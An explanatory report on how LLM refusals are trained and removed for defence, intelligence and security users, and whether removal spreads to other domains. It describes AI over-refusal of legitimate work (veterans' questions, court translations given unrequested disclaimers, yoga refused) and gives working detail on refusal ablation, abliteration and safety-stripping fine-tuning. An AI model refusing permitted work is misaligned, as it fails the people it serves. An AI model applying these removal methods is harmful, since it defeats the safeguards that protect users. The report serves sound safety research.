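# Relaxing AI refusals in one domain and its effects on safety in others

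## What refusals are and how they are removed

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline some requests, so a commercial chatbot will usually not explain how to build a bomb. In the strict sense, a model refuses when it declines to answer because it judges the request unsafe or against policy. Refusing a legitimate request, such as a novelist's question about poisons, is called over-refusal.

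Soldiers and intelligence analysts meet refusals more often than most people, because violence, weapons and terrorism are their ordinary subject matter. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. One of the 31 general-purpose models they tested refused 98.2% of them. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, so they have a stake in the problem, but defence users commonly complain about such refusals and want them removed.

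Removing refusals in only one subject area is harder. A scoped relaxation aims to lower refusals in that area, called the target domain, without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Any change in behaviour outside the target domain is an off-target effect. Whether a scoped relaxation works depends a good deal on how the model was trained to refuse.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. At this stage the model has no policy on which questions to answer. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a dangerous question with an answer, another question or a forum argument about the first.

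Models mostly learn to refuse in the next stage, post-training. Developers first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring system, often built from people's preferences between pairs of replies, rewards the better ones. Some of the examples and preferences concern harmful requests, where the good reply is a polite refusal. The model extends this pattern to requests that weren't in its training data, sometimes too far. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which too many safety examples made a model refuse harmless questions.

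*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to follow its safety policies. Each safety-related training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what an unsafe answer looks like. A model receives the request with the specification attached, reasons about it and replies, and a second model screens out unsafe replies. OpenAI then trains a model to produce the remaining reasoning and replies from the requests alone, so that it can apply the policy without being shown the specification. After that, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train the model against the same specification.

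Until 2025, models were mostly trained to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. OpenAI researchers show how brittle this was with two requests for the same electrical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one in neutral engineering language and flatly refused the one that began "Tell me how". For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A helpful but clearly unsafe reply scores zero (0.9 × 0 = 0), while a safe reply that gives only general guidance can still score above zero (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). In OpenAI's own controlled comparison, the new training made replies to ambiguous requests safer than refusal training did, and replies to openly malicious requests about as safe. This complicates the goal of removing refusals, because newer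 models withhold much of their information by answering in general terms instead of refusing.

Post-training may not be the only source of refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) introduced safety training during pretraining, and the models that received it earlier complied more readily with harmless requests. A model built this way would still have had some safety training even if its post-training included no refusal training.

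### What counts as a refusal

Models decline requests for several reasons, and only some of them concern safety. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) uses a taxonomy from earlier work that sorts these requests into five categories: incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate, "humanizing" and unsafe. Only declining an unsafe request counts as a refusal here. FitzGerald and colleagues had to separate the unsafe cases from the rest because one of their machine-written test sets included a question about "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming a carrier. They label a model's failure to answer such a question "lacks info".

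They also separate refusal from deflection, in which the model offers generalities or changes the subject without saying no. On the veterans' questions, MiniMax M2 deflected 21.3% of the time, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b never deflected and refused 97% of them outright.

Counting only refusals misses cases where a model completes a task but adds a warning. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use models on the court's own machines to draft translations and summaries of rulings, some of which describe sexual violence in detail. Given one such passage, Meta's Llama 3.3 refused the task, Google's Gemma 4 completed it with a content warning, and Alibaba's Qwen3 completed it without one. Over the whole test, Wuhrmann and colleagues found that Gemma refused 0.2% of translations and attached a disclaimer to 26.5%. Even a harmless-sounding warning gives a clerk who asked for a faithful translation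 unrequested commentary on the case.

The fourth kind of non-answer comes from separate classifiers that providers often run on a model's inputs and outputs. These return a stock message or nothing when they detect a forbidden topic. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call them system-level defences, as opposed to model-level defences such as refusal training. FitzGerald and colleagues got blank replies from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 12.8% of the veterans' questions and presume that such filters were the cause. This is the easy case for scoped relaxation, because switching off a filter changes no weights and so cannot alter how the model itself behaves on other subjects. However, everything else that the filter blocked will now get through.

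The borders between these categories are partly a matter of convention. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells its human raters to class a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. FitzGerald and colleagues would have called such a reply a deflection. The typical refusal is easier to recognise. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues examined 16 recent models across 14 categories of harm and found that their refusals were explicit and heavily moralising, softened mainly by the offer of a safer alternative.

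A model can also respond differently to the same request. The Swiss study put each request to each model three times. In most cases the model never refused or added a disclaimer, but it did so on only one run in 8.2% of cases and on all three in 6.0%. A test that makes each request once will misjudge many of these cases by chance, which matters when measuring whether refusals in another domain have changed by a few percentage points.

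### Three ways of relaxing refusals

An operator can remove some refusals without changing the model. In the Swiss study, a one-sentence standing instruction identifying the court halved Llama's refusal rate on a sample of difficult requests. The methods that raise the question of off-target effects go further and change the model itself.

The first method is fine-tuning on examples of compliance. The new examples pair harmful requests with answers instead of the refusals used in post-training, and training adjusts the weights until the model answers too. Nobody specifies which weights should change or how. Only the examples define the target domain, and how far compliance spreads beyond them depends on how the model generalises.

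Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes malicious users, who fine-tune a model to strip its safeguards, from well-meaning users, who fine-tune it for an ordinary task. Earlier work it cites found that harmless training data can weaken refusals too. A ministry that trains a model on its own logistics manuals might therefore weaken the model's refusals without intending to.

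Fine-tuning usually requires a model's weights, which developers of open-weight models publish and developers of closed models do not. However, some closed providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer sends examples and the provider adjusts a private copy of the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that fine-tuning through these services can undo refusals without giving customers the weights, and that users have got past providers' checks on training data.

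The second method, refusal ablation, involves no training examples of compliance and no training. It rests on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who reported it for 13 open-weight chat models. As a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers, its activations. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found a particular direction in that space, the refusal direction, whose strength tracks whether the model will refuse. Ablation erases whatever the model represents along it:

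x' = x − r(r·x)

Here x is the model's activations at one point in the text, and r is the refusal direction, a list with as many entries as x, scaled so that the arrow it describes has length 1. The dot product r·x, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, is the strength of the refusal direction in x. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that lies along r, and subtracting that part from x leaves x'. For example, in two dimensions, if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then r·x is 3 and x' is (0, 4). The second number is unchanged, but the first, which represented refusal, is now 0, so later steps of the computation can't use its original value.

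An operator can do this while the model runs, or permanently edit the weights so that no part of the model writes anything along r. Arditi and colleagues show that the two are mathematically equivalent. People who share such models call the weight edit abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Either way, the operator needs the weights or live access to the model's internal state, so an outside customer cannot do it to a closed model, though the developer could.

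The formula does not depend on the subject of the request. It applies in the same way to a question about artillery and a question about stalking an ex-partner, and it removes anything else the model stores along r. Plain ablation is therefore not limited to one domain. If other domains are unaffected, the reason must be how the model represents refusal, and the evidence on this is contested.

The third method is to leave refusals out from the start. Developers train a helpful-only model to follow instructions but don't train it to refuse harmful ones. They already make such models for internal tests, since testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses questions about them. Bowen and colleagues point out that a version of the product from before refusal training may never have existed, because developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time.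 They then have to build a helpful-only model on purpose. The survey by Bowen and colleagues also found that the labels for such models were unreliable. Anthropic reported tests on a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused, and a Meta model described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

Helpful-only training changes more of the model than the other two methods do, and having the model's weights is not enough to do it. It requires a pretrained model without refusal training, the post-training data and the computing power to repeat post-training, so in practice only the developer or a well-funded partner can do it. FitzGerald and colleagues favour a similar approach for military use. They would carry out full post-training, and perhaps an earlier stage too, without the safety data that makes models refuse military questions, but would keep other safety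 behaviours, such as those on harassment or personal information. They argue for this approach, which is designed to relax refusals only in the military domain, but have not built it.

### What the tests measure

The answer rate, the usual measure of success in the target domain, is the share of test requests that a model answers rather than refusing, deflecting or returning nothing. FitzGerald and colleagues compute it by searching each reply for stock phrases of refusal and passing suspected refusals to a second model, the judge, which sorts them into categories. When the judge assessed every reply without the phrase search, it often marked full answers as refusals, typically because the content had triggered its safety training. With the phrase search in place, three different judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time. This suggests that the labels are consistent,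 but the team had not yet checked them against a full set of human labels.

An answer rate depends on both the model and the questions. Models were expected to refuse the veterans' questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini answered 3.5% of them. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, covers matters such as rules of engagement and the handling of detainees. It reports an average accuracy of 94.3% for the same model, which leaves room for few refusals. A claim that models "refuse military questions" should therefore specify which questions were asked.

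Outside the target domain, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. The term comes from security research that compares techniques for tricking models, but the rate can also be measured by making the requests plainly. HarmBench is the most common test set in this literature. Mazeika and colleagues wrote its 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, after summarising the usage policies of four AI companies. The behaviours fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright violation. For most of them, a trained classifier determines whether the model's output displays the behaviour.

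A low compliance rate on HarmBench is good for a public chatbot. The rate is harder to interpret for a model relaxed for weapons work, because some of the benchmark's seven categories overlap with the job. A rise in compliance on chemical weapons might be part of what the customer ordered, depending on the customer, but a rise on harassment almost certainly is not. A single overall rate mixes the two, so only a breakdown by category can show how much of the change is off-target.

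*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of these misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis or what happens when you smash a mirror. A model trained on web text has been exposed to the wrong answers many times. The best model of 2021 gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access.

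In the original free-answer form, "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. A model that often declines to answer can therefore score well, and one that stops declining could score worse even if it is no more likely to accept false claims. FitzGerald and colleagues use the benchmark's multiple-choice form, where the model chooses among given answers, so this problem should be smaller.

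Neither form of TruthfulQA tests lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. A model that repeats the story about knuckles because it believes it fails TruthfulQA but is not lying. MASK first puts the model under pressure to say something false, then asks it about the same fact neutrally several times. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If a model's TruthfulQA score drops after someone removes its refusals, that is evidence that it makes more factual errors, but not evidence about whether it has become more or less deceptive.

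Percentage points and relative percentages are easy to confuse. If a model scores 70% on a test before a change, a fall of 10 percentage points takes it to 60%, while a relative fall of 10% takes it down 7 points, to 63%. Wuhrmann and colleagues report changes in test scores in points. FitzGerald and colleagues report answer rates in points but changes in task scores, including TruthfulQA, as relative percentages. Their summary uses both measures, giving a rise of 66.5 points in the answer rate and an average relative decrease of 2% on other military tasks. Comparing the two papers on TruthfulQA requires each model's starting score.

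## Four views on relaxing refusals for defence and intelligence users

### The demand for fewer refusals

The most detailed public measurement of how models respond to soldiers' questions is the benchmark that FitzGerald and colleagues built from the veterans' 221 questions. The questions' main author had spent 20 years in the US Special Forces. The veterans aimed for questions that soldiers often ask and that a model would probably refuse. The team tested 31 public models and three military models from EdgeRunner AI. Among the public models, the answer rate ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. Three of the 31 answered more than half of the questions, and ten answered fewer than a tenth.

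The table gives results, in percent, for twelve of the public models. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,500 questions that three language models wrote as variations on the veterans' questions.

| Model | Developer | Answered | Refused | Answered, machine-written variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7 | 25.8 | 86.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | xAI | 58.1 | 41.6 | 72.5 |
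| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 54.3 | 42.7 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 48.4 | 48.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.6 | 33.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 38.0 | 60.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | 28.5 | 64.6 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | xAI | 16.6 | 83.3 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 12.5 | 87.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2 | 95.2 | 15.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 1.8 | 98.2 | 16.1 |
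| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5 | 97.3 | 15.2 |

Answer rates cluster by company. Six OpenAI models answered between 1.5% and 12.5% of the veterans' questions, four Amazon models between 1.8% and 5.0%, and six Google models between 38.0% and 48.4%. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B answered at almost the same rate as its much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate therefore seems to depend more on what each company trained its models to refuse than on how capable the models are.

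These figures need some care, partly because EdgeRunner has a stake in them. The veterans also picked questions that models would probably refuse, so the rates don't measure how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary work. Every model answered a larger share of the machine-written variations than of the veterans' questions, perhaps because the models that wrote the variations had safety training and softened the wording. Models that did well on one set also did well on the other, with a correlation above 0.9. The newest models in the test date from late 2025.

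Intelligence agencies have a further problem because much of their material is secret. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic announced models for agencies that work in classified settings, and listed among the improvements that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The models can run in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic also said that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement includes no scores or refusal rates and does not explain how Anthropic reduced the refusals. It shows that a leading developer has relaxed refusals for these customers, but it does not show whether anything else changed.

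The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has asked for fewer refusals too. In July 2025 it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes with uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They include a later version of OpenAI's contract, which has a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates".

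The Department wanted that clause, but it is disputed whether the clause ever took effect. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the Department proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract doesn't include it.

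Officials complain about refusals, but also about limits that relaxing refusals would not fix. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who can do in 20 minutes at home, on a private Claude subscription, work that takes four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Department's general AI platform, which can't run agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect to an inbox.

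### A relaxation in the weights will spread

People who expect a relaxation to spread base their argument on how a model learns to refuse. A developer trains it to refuse a limited set of requests, and it then refuses many others it has never seen. It could hardly do that without learning something general, roughly that a request is harmful, which it applies to artillery and stalking alike. Training or editing the model to stop refusing artillery questions will then probably weaken that general judgement, because the model has no separate rule for artillery. The most direct support for this argument comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found a single refusal direction in each of 13 models.

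Refusal may also share mechanisms with behaviour unrelated to harm. Fafuła (2026) tested for this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task that models don't refuse. Each model received analysts' briefs on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and had to bet each week on whether each share would rise or fall. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference between an original model and its ablated version had to be a side effect of ablation.

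Ablated versions of a Google model and an Alibaba model bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points respectively. None of them beat the market. Fafuła concludes that deploying an "uncensored" model means deploying a different decision-maker. A commander using such a model to weigh a plan would want to know which way its judgement had shifted.

This is a draft by one independent researcher, and it covers two families of models. The ablated models came from a public catalogue, and their makers had tried to remove refusals in general. Someone who believes the effects spread across domains would expect a narrower edit to cause a smaller shift of the same kind, but Fafuła didn't test such an edit.

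A separate worry is that fine-tuning may teach a model a broader rule than its trainers intended. Suppose a ministry trains a model on a thousand exchanges in which an analyst asks about explosives and the model answers in full. These examples fit the rule "answer questions about explosives", but they fit "answer analysts", "answer whatever the user asks" and "harm doesn't matter" equally well. All four rules would produce the same answers, so nothing in the training corrects a model that adopts the wrong one. The ministry won't know which rule the model adopted until someone asks about another subject.

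Fafuła cites earlier research suggesting that this could happen in practice. It found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broadly harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

That finding may not carry over to defence work, because an accurate answer to a soldier's legitimate question isn't a bad example in the same sense. A model trained on such answers might treat them as appropriate work for a legitimate customer and keep its standards elsewhere. The ministry could also add examples in which the model still refuses requests about harassment or fraud, so that it doesn't learn to answer whatever the user asks, but this protects only the subjects the ministry thought to include.

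If relaxed refusals spread to other domains, the harm would depend on who uses the model. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI put the platform's users at 3 million civilian and military personnel. If a model relaxed for weapons questions also became more willing to help someone harass a colleague, a platform of that size would give access to a great many people who don't need its weapons answers.

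### A targeted edit can confine the change

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, argue the opposite out of practical need. They work for Cracken AI, which uses language models for authorised offensive security, meaning attacks on computer systems with the owner's agreement. The more often a model refuses to help with an attack, the less an automated agent can do before a person has to step in. They complain that safety training fails to distinguish between subjects, or between requests that could do great harm and requests that could do little, but they don't object to refusals in general.

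Their argument relies on studies, done after Arditi and colleagues' paper, that found refusal occupies several dimensions of a model's activations, with one dominant direction and others that carry different meanings. If a model represents refusals of different harms partly along different directions, someone could in principle erase the part that concerns one subject and leave the rest. Hadetskyi and colleagues also point out that Arditi and colleagues measured total refusals without breaking them down by subject. The results would have looked the same whether ablation removed refusals evenly or removed far more on some subjects than on others.

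Cracken AI's first attempts fit the view that relaxed refusals spread from one subject to others. An edit aimed at harmful requests in general made refusals collapse across all subjects, and so did one focused only loosely on cybersecurity. The researchers concluded that these edits had been too blunt. A more precisely targeted edit to Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, cut refusals of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused between 44% and 100% of requests in each of the other subjects.

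A fall to 44% is poor compared with an untouched model, but the researchers also compare it with the versions of Kimi K2 that people can already download with refusals removed, which refuse at most 20% of requests in any subject. A customer who would otherwise use one of those gets a safer model from a targeted edit, even if the edit also weakens refusals in other subjects. Editing also takes little computing time, with the whole study of 24 models using about 600 hours of processor time. A ministry could take an open-weight model, relax its refusals in-house for one kind of work, and run it on a ship with no outside connection.

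The evidence is thinner for weapons and intelligence than for hacking. Few of the 24 models lost refusals only in the target subject. Some lost them in every subject, and others barely changed. The researchers say that stronger tools work on the resistant models, but only by removing refusals in every subject. They add that success depends on how far the target subject lies from its neighbours inside the model, and that other target domains would need their own data and tests.

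Defence customers would also rarely want to relax refusals on only one subject, and the refusals they want to keep may be closely related to the ones they want to relax. An intelligence service might want a model to discuss explosives, surveillance and propaganda but still refuse to help an employee spy on a former partner.

### Defence models need post-training of their own

FitzGerald and colleagues accept editing only as a stopgap. Ablation raised the answer rate of their own military model with little loss of performance up to a point, but pushing the rate into the high 90s reduced performance on core tasks by 10% to 30%, which they call unacceptable. They want a model that answers every legitimate military question at full performance, because soldiers ask some of these questions in dangerous situations with little time. They think only a model never trained on the unwanted safety data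 can do that.

The argument is that developers usually train refusals into a model, and defence customers then damage the model by removing them. If the developer leaves the refusal examples out of post-training, the customer has no refusals to remove and so avoids that damage.

One comparison in the benchmark suggests that adding military training to an ordinary model isn't enough to stop it refusing. EdgeRunner's 20B model, which the company built by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b further on military material, answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same as gpt-oss-20b. The company's other model, EdgeRunner Medium, was fine-tuned from a model by the French company Mistral and answered 63.7%. The difference probably comes from how OpenAI and Mistral trained their models to refuse. However, FitzGerald and colleagues don't report a score for the Mistral model before its military training,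 so this training may have helped in one case and not in the other.

The proposal also addresses the worry about ambiguous examples. A developer that runs all of post-training can mix answers and refusals from the start, such as a full answer to a question about planning an ambush and a refusal to help harass someone. The model learns from the contrast where the boundary lies. A customer who fine-tunes a finished model has to move a boundary that someone else set, usually without seeing the examples used to set it.

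Someone still has to decide which refusals to remove. FitzGerald and colleagues list the behaviours that developers usually cover in safety training: physical violence, harassment, sexual material, deceptive content, personal information and unlawful impersonation. They would remove only the refusals that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission. For an infantry unit, that might mean refusals about violence and little else. An intelligence service deceives adversaries, collects personal information and sends people out under false names, so it could argue that refusals in half of these categories get in the way of its missions. The more refusals a customer removes, the closer the model comes to a helpful-only one.

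Training on the remaining refusals could bring over-refusal back. A model that learned to refuse harassment and impersonation might start refusing legitimate military questions that resemble them. Keeping other safety behaviours may therefore conflict with reaching zero refusals on military work.

FitzGerald and colleagues accept that developers must keep any model with reduced safety behaviours away from vulnerable groups such as children, and must use the best available security to protect models that are good at giving military information. They have a commercial interest in their conclusion, since a company that sells military models benefits if defence ministries believe they need specially made ones.

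Claude Gov may be the closest thing to a working example. Anthropic says it built the models on direct feedback from government customers. In its 2026 statement about its talks with the Department, it describes itself as the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security. It hasn't said whether it customised them as deeply as FitzGerald and colleagues recommend. Sriram, reporting for Reuters in March 2026 on Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, wrote that the company claimed to have loosened many of its standard restrictions. Those could be in the training, the filters or the terms of use.

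### Permissions should change and the weights should stay as they are

OpenAI has published the fullest statement of something close to this position. In late February 2026 it agreed to supply models for the Department's classified networks, and it explained the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI said it was not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safeguards, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside government staff. The contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to law and to established safety and oversight protocols.

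This arrangement appeals to people worried about off-target effects because it needs no change to the model. If the Department uses the same weights as everyone else, the company's safety tests on those weights still apply, and a relaxation for one office can't alter how the model treats another. The company can also widen a cleared unit's permissions and narrow them again the next day, which nobody can do with an edited copy of the weights that has already left the company. OpenAI also says that running the system itself lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It added that it remained unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

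OpenAI has ruled out supplying a helpful-only model under this agreement, which is a weaker promise than leaving the weights unchanged. A model with safety training can also be trained to refuse fewer military questions. OpenAI doesn't say that the Department gets the same weights as the public, and earlier in February it had announced a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil.

A bigger difficulty is that most refusals happen inside the model. External filters, which a provider can switch off, seem to explain few of the missing answers in the benchmark. Only two of the 31 public models returned blank replies, which probably come from a filter, on more than 3% of the veterans' questions. One was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and removing its filters could have raised its answer rate from 46.6% to 59.4% at most. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions and returned no blanks, so removing filters would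 not have raised its answer rate.

A provider can also grant permission by telling the model whom it is serving. One such sentence halved Llama's refusals of difficult requests at the Swiss court. Even if an instruction worked equally well on GPT-5.2, which is a guess, the model would still refuse nearly half of the veterans' questions. Defenders of the permissions approach could answer that a developer can train a model to respond to such instructions, so that it answers weapons questions for a verified soldier and refuses them for everyone else. That would work, but it again requires training the model to comply, and the model may learn other things from that training.

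OpenAI counts running everything in the cloud as a safeguard, because a model that never runs on a device in the field can't steer an autonomous weapon. But it means that soldiers without a connection can't use the model. The agreement also leaves out the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and OpenAI said in an update of 2 March that they would need a separate one.

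OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of other AI companies, which it said had reduced or removed their safety guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no company in that sentence and gave no evidence. Anthropic's account fits part of this description. Anthropic says that Claude Gov refuses less and that the company wanted to limit two uses by contract, but also that the model had its usual safety testing. Neither company has described supplying the Department with a helpful-only model.

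Anthropic's dispute with the Department was over those two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent reports that the Department insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk, and by September 2026 had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe a ruling that permanently blocked a key designation, but a federal appeals court upheld another designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

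The contract determines what the Department may do with a model, while the model's training determines what it will answer. A model can therefore refuse a soldier's request even if the contract permits every lawful use, or answer a request for a use the contract forbids. The Internet Governance Project, in *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), traces the dispute to Anthropic's belief that safety is built into the model. That may explain the company's outlook, but the two limits it fought for were contract terms, and OpenAI's published contract language contains no promise about how often its models will answer.

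### Where the views part

Several of these disagreements depend on facts about models that experiments can test. One is whether refusal is a single mechanism or several, because a single mechanism would have no separate military part to remove. Another is how far refusal rates fall in domains that developers did not mean to relax. Most customers could accept a drop of two or three percentage points on harassment requests, but few would accept a drop from 100% to 44%.

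The views also differ over what else changes along with refusals. Analysts need a model whose facts they can trust, so a loss of truthfulness could harm their work more than the refusals did. The model's wider conduct could also change. The post-training that FitzGerald and colleagues propose carries this risk as much as fine-tuning does, because both teach a model to help with violence and rely on it not to extend that permission to other behaviour.

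It is also unclear whether anyone can confine a relaxation for weapons or intelligence work, where the behaviour to keep and the behaviour to drop are so similar. A failure could go unnoticed. A defence customer that tested its new model only on military questions would see the answer rate rise, as intended, but would not detect changes in the model's other behaviour.

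## Whether refusal is one mechanism or several

If a single mechanism produces all of a model's refusals, it will be hard to remove only the military ones. If there are several, a narrow removal may be possible, as long as each mechanism covers different subjects. Researchers have studied this mainly through directions in a model's activations, because they can erase or strengthen a direction and then count the refusals.

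### The single-direction finding

Work by Arditi and colleagues supports the view that refusal is one mechanism. They studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found a single direction in each model's activations that affected refusal. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction erased, they refused far fewer and wrote harmful replies instead. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous.

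The researchers needed both tests because a model might stop refusing after an erasure if the edit had damaged something more general, such as its ability to process the request. That explanation looks unlikely if adding the same direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics also barely changed in most models, though TruthfulQA scores fell.

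Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also don't know whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as "harm" or "danger."

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" includes a result suggesting that the direction isn't the whole mechanism in every model. After an edit that erased the direction, Meta's Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% of HarmBench requests when it ran without its standard safety instructions, but with only 4.4% when it ran with them. Something other than the erased direction could probably still produce refusals. The edited Qwen 72B complied with just under 80% either way.

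### Several directions that control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more directions with the same two effects and found many, which they describe as a cone. A two-dimensional cone could, for example, contain every arrow that points somewhere from east to north. Erasing any one direction in a refusal cone makes the model refuse less. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

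The effect weakened as the cones gained dimensions, and more of the directions inside them did little. It weakened less in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. A plausible reason is that the 14B model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model, which leaves more room for distinct directions.

A cone alone doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms, because its directions could all act on the same one. Even two directions at right angles can affect each other. Erasing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at that point in the computation, but each later layer computes new values from the old ones, so the other can still change there. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one refusal direction, another at right angles to it became weaker in later layers, and erasing the second weakened the first.

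They therefore set a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if erasing either one leaves the other just as strong at every layer. Strength is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They found several directions that came close to this standard and still controlled refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several together removed more refusals than erasing any one of them.

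This is good evidence against a single refusal direction, but it doesn't show that different mechanisms handle different subjects. The researchers trained all their directions towards the same target replies and, like Arditi and colleagues, counted refusals across a mixture of harmful requests. If each of five mechanisms responds to every kind of harm, a customer still couldn't relax refusals only on artillery questions by removing any of them.

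### Distinct directions that act alike

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the customer's question because it sorts requests by kind. It computes a separate direction for each of eleven kinds in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that a model declines because they are incomplete, have no answer, exceed its abilities or treat it as a person. The eleventh is over-refusal.

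The directions differed. The table gives cosine similarities between some of them in Gemma 2.

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crime | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
| Help with crime and unqualified advice | 0.80 |
| Help with crime and incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

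The directions for different kinds of request differ by more than chance would produce, since two samples of the same kind of request gave directions with a similarity of about 0.97 to 0.99. The six safety and policy directions are fairly similar to one another, with similarities between 0.51 and 0.92, and less similar to the rest.

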